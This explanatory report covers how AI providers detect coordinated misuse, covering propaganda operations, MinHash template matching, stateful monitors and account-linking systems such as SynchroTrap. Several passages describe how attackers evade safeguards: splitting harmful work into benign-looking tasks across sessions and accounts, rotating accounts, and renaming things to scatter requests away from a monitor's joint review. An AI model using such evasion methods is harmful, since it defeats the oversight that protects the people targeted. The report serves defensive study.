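Banks and social platforms mostly see the results of an operation, such as a payment or a post. An AI provider that stores exchanges can also read the drafts and instructions behind them. Anthropic notes that it may therefore find a propaganda campaign while its operators are still building it, whereas a social platform usually sees the campaign once its posts are circulating. Some operators are candid at this stage, such as the person behind a Bangladeshi campaign who wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Most reveal less, so a provider also has to look at how they phrase their requests, how they organise the work and what their separate sessions show when read together.

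### Batches and templates

The Bangladeshi campaign, GTG-54006, made up news in Bengali to promote the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. One person ran it with a program called "fake_news_3.py", which prompted Claude to generate fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image-generator prompts. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

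Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which makes 100 batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. If the operator spread them evenly, each account produced only three or four batches, few enough that a reviewer who saw a single account might not have noticed a routine. The same unusual combination in 29 accounts is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

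A Kenyan campaign, GTG-54004, had an equally rigid format. Its operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator also asked for the tweets to look like spontaneous comments from the public.

Anthropic traced the operation GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that used one Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites. Every prompt specified a reply in the same JSON structure (a text format that software can read), with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

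None of these formats is suspicious in itself. Developers ask for fixed JSON when a program has to read the reply, and marketing agencies routinely order posts in batches. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. A detector trained to recognise the template would have flagged the retail advertisements along with the political content.

The content gives a provider better grounds for a decision. LKM had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and it signed the articles with the names of invented journalists. An honest agency might write for clients on both sides of an argument, but it would have trouble explaining why it made up journalists. Even the Kenyan shop promotions were partly deceptive, since the operator disguised advertising as ordinary people's tweets.

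### Finding near-duplicates

Operators often change a few words of a template between uses, so a search for identical text would miss many copies. A common solution is to break each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. Take two invented prompts, "write 50 tweets praising the minister" and "write 50 tweets praising the toaster". Each contains four three-word shingles, and three of these appear in both prompts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets of shingles, *A* and *B*, is the number they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

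*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Here that is 3 / 5, or 0.6.

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow when there are millions of prompts. MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives each shingle a random-looking number that is always the same for that shingle. For each prompt, the provider keeps only the smallest number, then repeats this with other hash functions to build the list. The table shows five hash functions, with the numbers simplified to run from 1 to 5.

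| Shingle | Prompt | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 | Hash 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write 50 tweets | Both | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 tweets praising | Both | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| tweets praising the | Both | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| praising the minister | Minister | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| praising the toaster | Toaster | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Smallest, minister prompt** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
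| **Smallest, toaster prompt** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers match for three of the five hash functions, which gives an estimate of 0.6. This works because the shingle with the lowest number is equally likely to be any of the five shingles, and the two prompts' smallest numbers match only when it is one of the three they share. Five functions would usually give a less accurate estimate than this. With 100 functions, the typical error would be about 0.05.

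The provider also needs to avoid comparing every pair of prompts. It can split the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compare only prompts that agree on at least one whole group. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰.

It is about 80 percent for the minister and the toaster. It is almost 100 percent for pairs of prompts with a similarity of 0.9 and less than 1 percent for pairs with a similarity of 0.2, so the provider skips most unrelated pairs.

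For a campaign like GTG-54006, this would probably work better on the program's instructions than on Claude's replies, because each batch contained new headlines. Anthropic says it built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures" but does not describe the method.

Shared templates are the main source of false alarms. People copy prompts from courses and websites, and everyone who installs the same writing tool may send the same hidden instructions to the model. A template that appears in thousands of unrelated accounts is probably popular. A provider can exclude well-known templates and give more weight to rare ones, but a new marketing course could still make a hundred honest customers look like a network. Operators can have a model reword each prompt, which removes most of the short runs of text the prompts share, so the provider has to compare their meaning instead.

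### Reports to the boss

Abusive organisations have started to use AI to write their paperwork, such as Date Bait's daily team reports. In a propaganda operation, this paperwork may be most of what the provider sees.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, discusses internal reporting in a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russian operation, mentioned earlier, used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly did not see the operators create campaign content with its models. A filter that looked only for propaganda would therefore have missed most of what these accounts did.

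The public side of the Russian operation was also fairly convincing. Its front organisation, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of its published material appeared to be original research by local employees who worked in good faith. The center was also described in internal reports by the operators, and OpenAI believes the operators controlled it through an invented woman called "Mia Clark".

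OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a similar example from a group that probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The group asked ChatGPT for comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that opinion, so the comments alone proved little. But the group also had ChatGPT polish its work reports, which discussed building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. A user in another group of accounts described the social media accounts they ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

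Some operators also manage their staff through the model. GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, ran a pro-Russian radio campaign whose stories mostly looked like the work of a local journalist. The operator had Claude write employment contracts and score the staff's articles, and these revealed more than the stories did about who controlled the station. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Along with the scores, Claude recommended whom to keep or dismiss. When it pointed out that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

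Standing instructions and templates can also reveal an operation's purpose. In GTG-84002, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, Claude received a file in session after session stating that the aim was to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and naming the senior officials who were to receive the work. GTG-14020, a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, used a template with a section for each target's exploitable weaknesses. The template made the purpose of the research clear, even though a single completed file might have passed for background research on a cardinal.

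A lawful call centre also writes shift reports, scores its staff and translates instructions for them. Because ordinary businesses far outnumber scam compounds, an automatic search for such documents would mostly find honest employers. The reviewer has to look at what the organisation measures and plans. A call centre might record sales and complaints, while Date Bait recorded how much money it could extract from each man before blocking him. A marketing agency might study how Facebook recommends posts, but it has little honest reason to stockpile replacement accounts in case Facebook bans the ones it uses.

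An incriminating report may not belong to the person who uploads it. A journalist, or an employee planning to go to the police, could ask a model to translate a leaked report. The evidence is therefore strongest when the user's other work matches the report. The Chinese group, for example, described its methods and also generated comments that appeared on X.

### What sets the riskiest hackers apart

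In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested whether counting the kinds of help an account asks for is a good way to find dangerous hackers. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

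Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The points were added because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one component was zero. Someone who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone, for instance, would have scored zero.

The median account used 16 techniques. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in risk. Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the score. Whether people used the chat product, the API or Claude Code also made little difference.

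The type of technique was more informative. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. These accounts scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most attackers used the model to prepare, typically by writing malware or disguising it, while the riskiest also used it inside a victim's network. The scoring method may explain part of the gap in scores, because an attacker already inside a network has more potential impact.

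Guru and colleagues argue that the best future indicator will be scaffolding, the code and tools that people build around a model so that it can carry out many steps by itself. Their main example is the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which the attackers connected ordinary security-testing tools to Claude Code and let it run them. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

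This is a reasonable prediction, but the study did not test it across the 832 accounts. ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, so the researchers could not count how many accounts had built one. The argument rests mainly on one exceptional case. Anthropic also selected accounts it had enough detail about, so they may not represent all the hackers it banned.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the study to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues see more attackers using AI for live operations, but say better detection may explain some of the increase.

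A provider would also need to know how often innocent customers show the same signs, which can't be measured from a sample of banned accounts. Security testers hired by a company to break into its network use many of the same techniques, including lateral movement, and build scaffolding too, often from the same public tools. The operator of GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that stole AI companies' keys, kept a scope file for each target and compiled the confirmed findings into a report, as a professional testing firm would.

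A security tester has the target's permission and an intruder doesn't, but requests usually don't mention permission, or include only a claim of it that anyone could type. Anthropic therefore runs a Cyber Verification Program that lets defenders continue with riskier work that attackers also do. Verification cannot settle every case. One hacker in the ShinyHunters investigation claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same hacker had broken into and extorted.

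### Harm divided between sessions

Many safeguards examine a single request or conversation. The case of GTG-30006, an Iranian hacker who built surveillance tools for use against people in Iran, shows the weakness of this approach. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when, in later sessions, the hacker divided the work into smaller tasks, many of which looked like ordinary web development.

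A login page and a program that forwards what people enter in a form are both normal things to build, but someone can combine them under another company's logo to steal passwords. No reviewer could reliably infer that purpose from either piece alone, and refusing to help with both would turn away many web developers.

The same difficulty arose in GTG-27006, where a Russian procurement manager used Claude to help obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found each request for a price quote, tender document or supplier list mundane, but the manager's briefings to a director openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer with access to the whole account could connect the requests to their purpose.

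Whole-account review also protects innocent customers. A single request to copy a bank's login page may look alarming, but the rest of the account might show that the customer designs training exercises for that bank's employees. However, even a complete account history would have shown only part of GTG-30006's project, which was spread across 16 separate organisations registered with Anthropic, each with a single user.

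### Monitors that keep a memory

People cannot read every account's history, so researchers have built automated monitors that remember earlier activity. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested one that looks for a single attack divided among many accounts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, based only on the current conversation.
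2. The monitor converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious examples. The monitor adds up the highest scores and checks whether the total passes a threshold.
4. If it does, or if one request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

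Suppose the monitor refuses a single request only if it scores above 0.9, and five related conversations each score 0.5. None would be refused alone, but their total of 2.5 could trigger a joint review. This review takes a lot of computation, so the monitor reserves it for a small share of requests, and about 99 percent of traffic has almost no added delay.

The researchers hid attacks in a stream of harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that assessed each conversation separately. Recall here means the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something.

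| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0 percent | 2.72 percent |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1 to 87.2 percent | 2.35 to 3.09 percent |
| 100 | Without memory | 55 percent | 1.47 percent |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8 percent | 1.47 percent |

Memory helped in both streams, but it did not make either monitor accurate enough to ban people automatically. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor, with a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, would interrupt about 400 harmless ones and still miss about a third of the attacks. On a real service, harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of memory shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

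The test also left out the hardest distinction a real provider would have to make, between criminals and the students and professional testers who do much the same work. The harmful tasks came from capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which people practise breaking into computers, and the researchers treated these as forbidden for the experiment. The harmless traffic came from collections of coding and web-browsing tasks.

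Brown and colleagues then had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The attackers sometimes avoided joint review by changing names and vocabulary, which scattered related requests among different groups. Ambiguous examples also stayed in a group's memory too long, which caused false alarms about harmless users. The researchers changed the monitor to reduce both problems.

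The monitor also unexpectedly caught people trying to trick the model into dropping its restrictions, because they reused variants of the same trick across sessions and user names. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation increased detection only at first.

Other studies agree that memory is useful but differ mainly on what a monitor should remember. *Magnet* (2026) recommends tracking what a user has enabled the model to produce over time, separately from what the user seems to intend. It also found that reducing a user's history to a single measure works poorly, because irrelevant content can hide the signal. For a web developer with a long list of projects, most of the history would be irrelevant.

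Tracking accumulated capability can make lawful experts look suspicious. A security tester may gradually assemble everything needed for a break-in, and a monitor that ignored intent would rate the tester as a greater risk every month. The method seems better suited to selecting accounts for review than to deciding which ones to close.

Determined attackers can still defeat these systems. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) built a monitor that reasoned over many separate inputs and found that attacks split into harmless-looking parts could often get past it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines cases where a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together. It keeps the visible traffic the same while varying whether the accounts belong to one team or to several independent users. A monitor that sees only this traffic has to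 treat both cases the same way, so it could mistake thirty students working on the same security exercise for one attacker with thirty accounts.

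## Linking accounts that act together

Thirty students and an attacker with thirty accounts might send identical requests, but a provider can use signup and payment records to tell them apart. The students probably signed up at different times and pay with thirty different cards, while the attacker may have opened every account in one afternoon using two cards. A provider can use overlaps like these to group accounts into a cluster, a set of accounts that it judges to be under common control because they share signals.

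### Drawing the graph

Linking accounts usually starts with a graph in which each account is a node and an edge joins two accounts that share a payment card, a device, a network address, a sign-up pattern or a distinctive prompt. Each edge is weighted by how strongly the shared feature suggests that the same operation controls both accounts.

*Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* notes that a single fake account may have a real-sounding name and a believable profile, so its method finds groups of accounts that one actor registered and classifies each group as a whole. Two hundred email addresses made of a first name and four digits stand out when they are registered in the same hour, even though any one of them would look ordinary.

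*Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues, 2018) makes the same case for behaviour, since an operator can change how often one bot posts but will find it harder to hide what many bots do together. In its Twitter data on six events, including elections and the Black Lives Matter protests, bots interacted with humans more than with other bots, whereas the fox8 accounts followed and answered one another. An analyst who linked only accounts that talked to each other would have found fox8 but missed many of the bots in these six datasets. A model provider's customers normally have no contact with one another through the service, so the provider has to link accounts by shared features and similar behaviour.

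### Why a rare feature counts for more

Suppose a share *q* of all accounts has some feature, such as a particular network address. Two unrelated accounts both have it with probability *q* × *q*. If one operator controls both accounts and always uses the same address, the probability is *q*, because the second account simply repeats the first. The match is therefore 1/*q* times as likely under common control. Taking the logarithm gives a weight:

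*w* = log₁₀(1/*q*).

The table applies this to an invented provider with 10 million accounts.

| Shared feature | Accounts that have it | 1/*q* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 5 | 2,000,000 | 6.3 |
| Unusual sign-up pattern | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Address of a popular VPN | 100,000 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Browser version | 4,000,000 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

If the odds that two randomly chosen accounts have the same controller are one in a million, sharing the VPN address raises them only to one in 10,000, while sharing the card raises them to two to one. The study of retweets in the 2019 UK election used the same logic in giving more weight to obscure messages.

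The weights can be added only if the features are independent. A program that registers accounts in bulk may produce both the odd sign-up pattern and the odd email domain, and adding the two weights would count one piece of evidence twice. The formula also assumes that the operator always reuses the feature. If only one in ten pairs of the operator's accounts shares a card, the ratio for the card falls to about a tenth of its value. Common control also does not prove abuse, since the five accounts on one card could belong to a family or a small shop.

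A shared network address is weaker evidence that two accounts are linked when more people use that address, and for the busiest addresses it is almost no evidence. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) counted the people who logged in to Facebook from each address on one day. Most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000.

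### SynchroTrap step by step

Cao and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook, built a system called SynchroTrap that links accounts by what they do and when. In one example, a group of 450 accounts promoted diet pills by uploading spam photos. Over a week, the group switched among a small set of IP addresses and uploaded many photos from each. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were much more spread out in time and came from far more IP addresses.

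The authors attribute such patterns to money. An attacker has a limited number of machines and often a customer who has ordered a certain number of likes by a certain date, so the accounts tend to act from the same places or on the same targets at about the same time. SynchroTrap looks for this in five steps:

1. It separates activity by type, so that it compares photo uploads with photo uploads and logins with logins.
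2. It matches two accounts' actions if they came from the same address, or had the same target, within a set time window, for example an hour.
3. For each pair of accounts, it calculates the Jaccard similarity of their actions over a longer period such as a week, just as a provider might for the shingles of two prompts.
4. It draws an edge between pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts connected by any chain of edges form a cluster.
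5. It discards small clusters, and security staff inspect samples of the accounts in the rest.

Suppose one account performed 40 actions and another performed 50, and 30 of them match. Together they performed 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different actions, so their similarity is 30 / 60, or 0.5. If the second account had performed 400 actions, the same 30 matches would give a similarity of 30 / 410, or about 0.07. Dividing by the number of different actions keeps very active accounts from looking similar to all the others just because they do a lot.

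Requiring the same address or target also greatly reduces computation, because the system never compares most pairs of accounts. But a cluster of 200 machines still took a few hours to process a day's data and about 15 hours to run the weekly calculation, so SynchroTrap could not stop an attack as it happened.

Facebook ran the system on five types of activity on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2013, it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts.

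| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0 percent |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7 percent |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100 percent |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100 percent |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100 percent |

Facebook's other defences had missed most of these accounts, including 98 percent of the ones SynchroTrap caught through logins. Those defences mainly looked for sudden changes in activity, so this is a strong argument for comparing accounts with each other.

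Facebook's security team estimated the precision figures by inspecting random samples, but Cao and colleagues do not give the sample sizes. They could not measure recall because nobody knew how many malicious accounts there were. The system discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, since nearly all the accounts in larger ones turned out to be malicious. It would therefore have discarded a cluster the size of GTG-54006, the Bangladeshi news fabricator with 29 Claude accounts.

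The owner of a "malicious" account may have done nothing wrong, so a cluster can be almost perfectly accurate about which accounts acted together and still consist mostly of victims' accounts. When the team classified a sample of accounts from the app-installation campaigns, they found that attackers had taken over 42.9 percent through malware and 21.4 percent through social engineering, which means tricking the owner. Only 28.6 percent were fake. All the published percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been as small as 14.

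### CopyCatch and groups that like the same pages

An earlier Facebook system, *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), searched for whole groups directly. It defined a suspicious group as at least *n* users who had all liked the same *m* pages, with the likes for each page falling inside a set time window. The working version allowed a few missing likes per user. CopyCatch assumed that a user can perform an action only once, which is true of liking a page but not of logging in or uploading photos. SynchroTrap removed that assumption.

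Unlike SynchroTrap, which links accounts through chains of edges, CopyCatch requires each member of a group to match most of the group's pages. This is an advantage because an account can't join just by resembling one member.

The method also limits what a large pool of accounts can achieve. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with made-up limits of 20 users, 5 pages and one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts who had used up those limits would then have to keep new likes on a page below 20 a week, or about three a day, to avoid forming another suspicious group. No platform could impose such a strict limit on one user.

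When Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters in February 2013, all 22 involved deceit. Five consisted of fake accounts. In the other 17, attackers had used malware, stolen passwords or trickery to exploit people's accounts, and 13 of those cases involved malicious browser extensions.

A model provider can link accounts whose requests use the same rare template within an hour of each other. The template has to be rare because thousands of unrelated customers schedule jobs to start exactly on the hour. Linking requests by similar meaning is less reliable. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that had no shared address or target to match, and it interrupted some harmless conversations while still missing many attacks.

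### When real people lend their accounts

All of these methods can find a group, but defenders face a harder case when its members are real customers, as in the collusion networks that sold fake popularity on Facebook. People let a service use their accounts to like other members' posts, and received likes in return. They also watched advertisements or paid a fee. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (Farooqi et al., 2017) describes how the services exploited popular third-party Facebook apps with weak security settings to obtain access tokens, the digital keys that let an app act on a user's behalf.

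*Fake 'Likes' and Targeting Collusion Networks* (Voelker, 2020) describes a study of collusion networks on Facebook that found more than a million users, more than 20 services, and vulnerabilities in over half of the top 100 third-party apps. Facebook could tell which accounts, apps and services took part, but it could not simply close the accounts, because they belonged to legitimate users it wanted to keep, or the apps, because millions of other people used them. Changing how the apps authenticated would have made work harder for honest developers.

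The researchers therefore worked with Facebook to test less drastic measures. They first restricted the tokens, with measures ranging from a daily limit on each token's actions to cancelling every newly identified token each day. The networks adapted to all of these restrictions. The researchers then limited activity from the addresses of the machines that sent the likes, and from autonomous systems, which are large blocks of addresses run by one organisation. This undermined nearly all of the networks' activity.

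The likely explanation is that the networks had plenty of tokens but far fewer places to send from. Members could replace cancelled tokens, but new servers on another company's network required money and effort. It helps defenders to know which of an operation's resources is hardest to replace, and in this case the accounts were easier to replace than the servers.

A network of willing members could also weaken SynchroTrap's comparison of pairs. If a service with a million members picked 500 at random for each order of likes, a member who took part in 100 orders would share an average of only 0.05 orders with any other given member. Almost no pair would have enough matching actions for SynchroTrap to link them with an edge, even though one service controlled every like.

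If a model provider closes an account over a stolen or shared API key, it punishes the account's legitimate owner. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes malware that takes API keys and session tokens from the browser. Session tokens keep a user logged in, so an attacker who replays one skips the password and any second login check.

The comparison has limits. Facebook's users knew they were lending out their accounts, even if they didn't realise how much control they were giving away, whereas the owner of a stolen key is a victim. Blocking networks may also work less well against these thieves, who connect through proxy networks, according to Okta, which sells login security. A provider can instead let a business's key work only from that business's own servers. Proxies would then not help a thief, who would have to send requests from inside the business's network.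 Customers whose software runs on employees' laptops could not easily use this restriction.

### One wrong edge

Accounts often share features even though their users have never met. Everyone in an office may reach the internet through one address, a university may pay for thousands of students with one card, and a VPN or reseller relay puts strangers behind the same server. Shared tools are also weak evidence that hackers are working together. Anthropic notes that publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, by contrast, used their own tools and ways of working. Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation, which requires a kind of judgement that identifying a shared card does not.

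False links are especially harmful in SynchroTrap because it uses single-linkage clustering, which decides whether to merge two clusters by their most similar pair of accounts. Suppose a scam has 120 accounts and a university department has 90. With a minimum cluster size of 200, the system would ignore both. But if a student uses the scammers' VPN server at about the same time as a scammer, and this creates an edge between their accounts, the two groups merge into one cluster of 210 and the system flags every account.

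Even a very accurate test for edges would often cause this. There are 120 × 90 = 10,800 pairs with one account in each group. If the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in 10,000, the chance of at least one false edge between the groups is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 66 percent.

Requiring two edges before merging the groups reduces the chance to about 29 percent, and requiring three reduces it to about 10 percent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because one coincidence can produce many false edges at once, as when twenty students use the same VPN server. It would help more to require edges of different kinds, such as an address and a card, and to ignore any address that thousands of accounts use. An address should also stop counting after a while, because internet companies reassign addresses to new customers.

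An account's connection to a confirmed scammer becomes less reliable with each link between them. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that every link is correct is about 73 percent for an account three links away and 53 percent for one six links away. Single-linkage clustering treats both accounts as full members of the cluster.

### Eight freelancers and GTG-27005

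Accounts can be linked correctly without all being abusive. In the case that Anthropic tracks as GTG-27005, eight of the nine linked accounts did only ordinary freelance work. A detector that treated the whole cluster as abusive would have had a precision of 11 percent, even if Anthropic had linked every account correctly.

When one of nine linked accounts is caught breaking the rules, how a provider should treat the other eight depends on who was using them. One person might do paid work on eight accounts and something forbidden on the ninth. That person could use the eight to return after a ban, so the harmless content on them would not count for much. Nine freelancers who share a flat, an employer or a reseller could produce the same links between accounts, but eight of them would have done nothing wrong.

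More evidence of the same kind, such as a second shared address, can't settle this because it would fit people sharing a flat as well as a single operator. The provider needs evidence about who is doing the work, such as whether two accounts are ever active at the same moment, serve the same clients, or pick up documents where the other left off. A link to a known offender is a good reason to examine an account, but the provider needs to find abuse in that account's own record before calling it abusive, whatever action it then considers.

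### What providers reveal about their methods

Anthropic's February 2026 report on distillation describes in unusual detail how a provider links accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads work across many accounts to get more done and avoid detection. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one campaign.

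The prompts also linked the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might write. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic then connected each group of accounts to an organisation. It cites matching network addresses, request metadata (details attached to a request other than its text), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax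 redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

Once a provider has attributed a campaign to an organisation, it can try to stop that organisation rather than individual accounts, and can treat a new account with matching metadata as the organisation returning. If it only bans accounts, each replacement starts with a clean record. Attribution also helps when requests are relayed through a reseller. Shared cards and servers would lead an investigator only to the reseller, while metadata and prompts can point to the customer behind a particular request. In such cases, individual requests or sessions make better graph nodes than accounts do.

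However, attribution adds another chance of error. An employee might use a relay for a private project, and someone trying to incriminate a competitor could forge some kinds of metadata. Agreement between independent records is therefore stronger evidence than any single record.

Companies keep the most useful details secret. Facebook did not allow Cao and colleagues to publish SynchroTrap's settings, and Beutel and colleagues withheld CopyCatch's limits for security reasons. Anthropic says it has built classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools for detecting coordination across large numbers of accounts, but it does not say which metadata it relied on or give their error rates.

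Keeping thresholds secret is easy to defend, because an operator who knew that the minimum cluster size was 200 could use only 199 accounts. Secrecy about error rates is harder to justify, because publishing the number of linked accounts that turned out to be harmless would help an attacker very little, and customers could learn a great deal from it about the risk of sharing an address with someone who misuses the model. The count of eight in nine for GTG-27005 is one such figure, but it covers a single case.

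## From signals to a decision about an account

A shared payment card or server can show that two accounts are linked, but a provider still has to decide what to do about each one. It could close both, ask their owners for identification, or leave them open and keep watching. The choice depends on how likely each account is to be abusive, how much harm it could do, and how much a mistake would harm the customer.

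### One account's path through a provider

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full procedures, but their policies and case reports suggest a rough order of the steps. In an invented example, someone using an account for a romance scam asks a model to translate "The hotel needs your deposit tonight, my love".

Automatic filters check the request first. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers, versions of Claude set up to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor one conversation at once. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists similar tools, along with blocklists and software that recognises copies of known illegal files. The translation would probably get through, because people also write such things to partners they really are meeting.

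The provider can then score the account as a whole. For example, it might be two days old and have requested the same translation with eleven different men's names. OpenAI says its systems analyse both behaviour and content, but it does not say how much weight it gives each. A high score can prompt a search for linked accounts, which might find twelve others that use the same payment card.

Human reviewers usually get involved around this point. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They then dismiss it, act on it or refer it for closer investigation. OpenAI describes this process mainly for threats of violence, but it says in its EU report for 2024 that investigators also search for fraud and act on the accounts involved. In the invented scam, an investigator who opened all thirteen accounts might find a daily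 report listing each man and what he had paid, which would explain the translation.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators then identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the company's classifiers, and share their findings with others where relevant. A provider can act without identifying who is responsible. Facebook's *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (2018) explains why the company closed 32 pages and accounts without naming anyone. A known account of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had helped run one of the pages, but genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's content, and another group could have copied its methods. Facebook could still close the pages and accounts because its rules applied regardless of who had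 broken them.

Finally, the account holder can appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned users can log in to reach an appeal form. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through customer support, and its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company may reassess the decision in light of new information.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, too many for investigators to examine individually, so the outcome for most customers depends on how well the automatic stages combine their evidence.

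### Adding up the evidence

One way to combine signals is to give each a likelihood ratio. When a test flags an account, the ratio is the test's recall divided by its false positive rate, which shows how many times as often the test flags abusive accounts as innocent ones. The provider starts with the odds that any account is abusive and multiplies them by the ratio for each signal. Taking logarithms, as with the weights for shared cards and addresses, turns the multiplication into addition:

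log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its first test has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The provider then runs a second, independent test on the flagged accounts, with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent.

| Group of accounts | Abusive | Innocent | Share abusive |
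|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Flagged by the first test | 900 | 9,990 | 8 percent |
| Flagged by both tests | 720 | About 200 | 78 percent |

More than nine in ten of the accounts flagged by the first test are innocent, even though it catches 90 percent of abusive accounts and flags only 1 percent of innocent ones. There are 999 innocent accounts for every abusive one, so the innocent accounts it flags far outnumber the abusive ones it catches.

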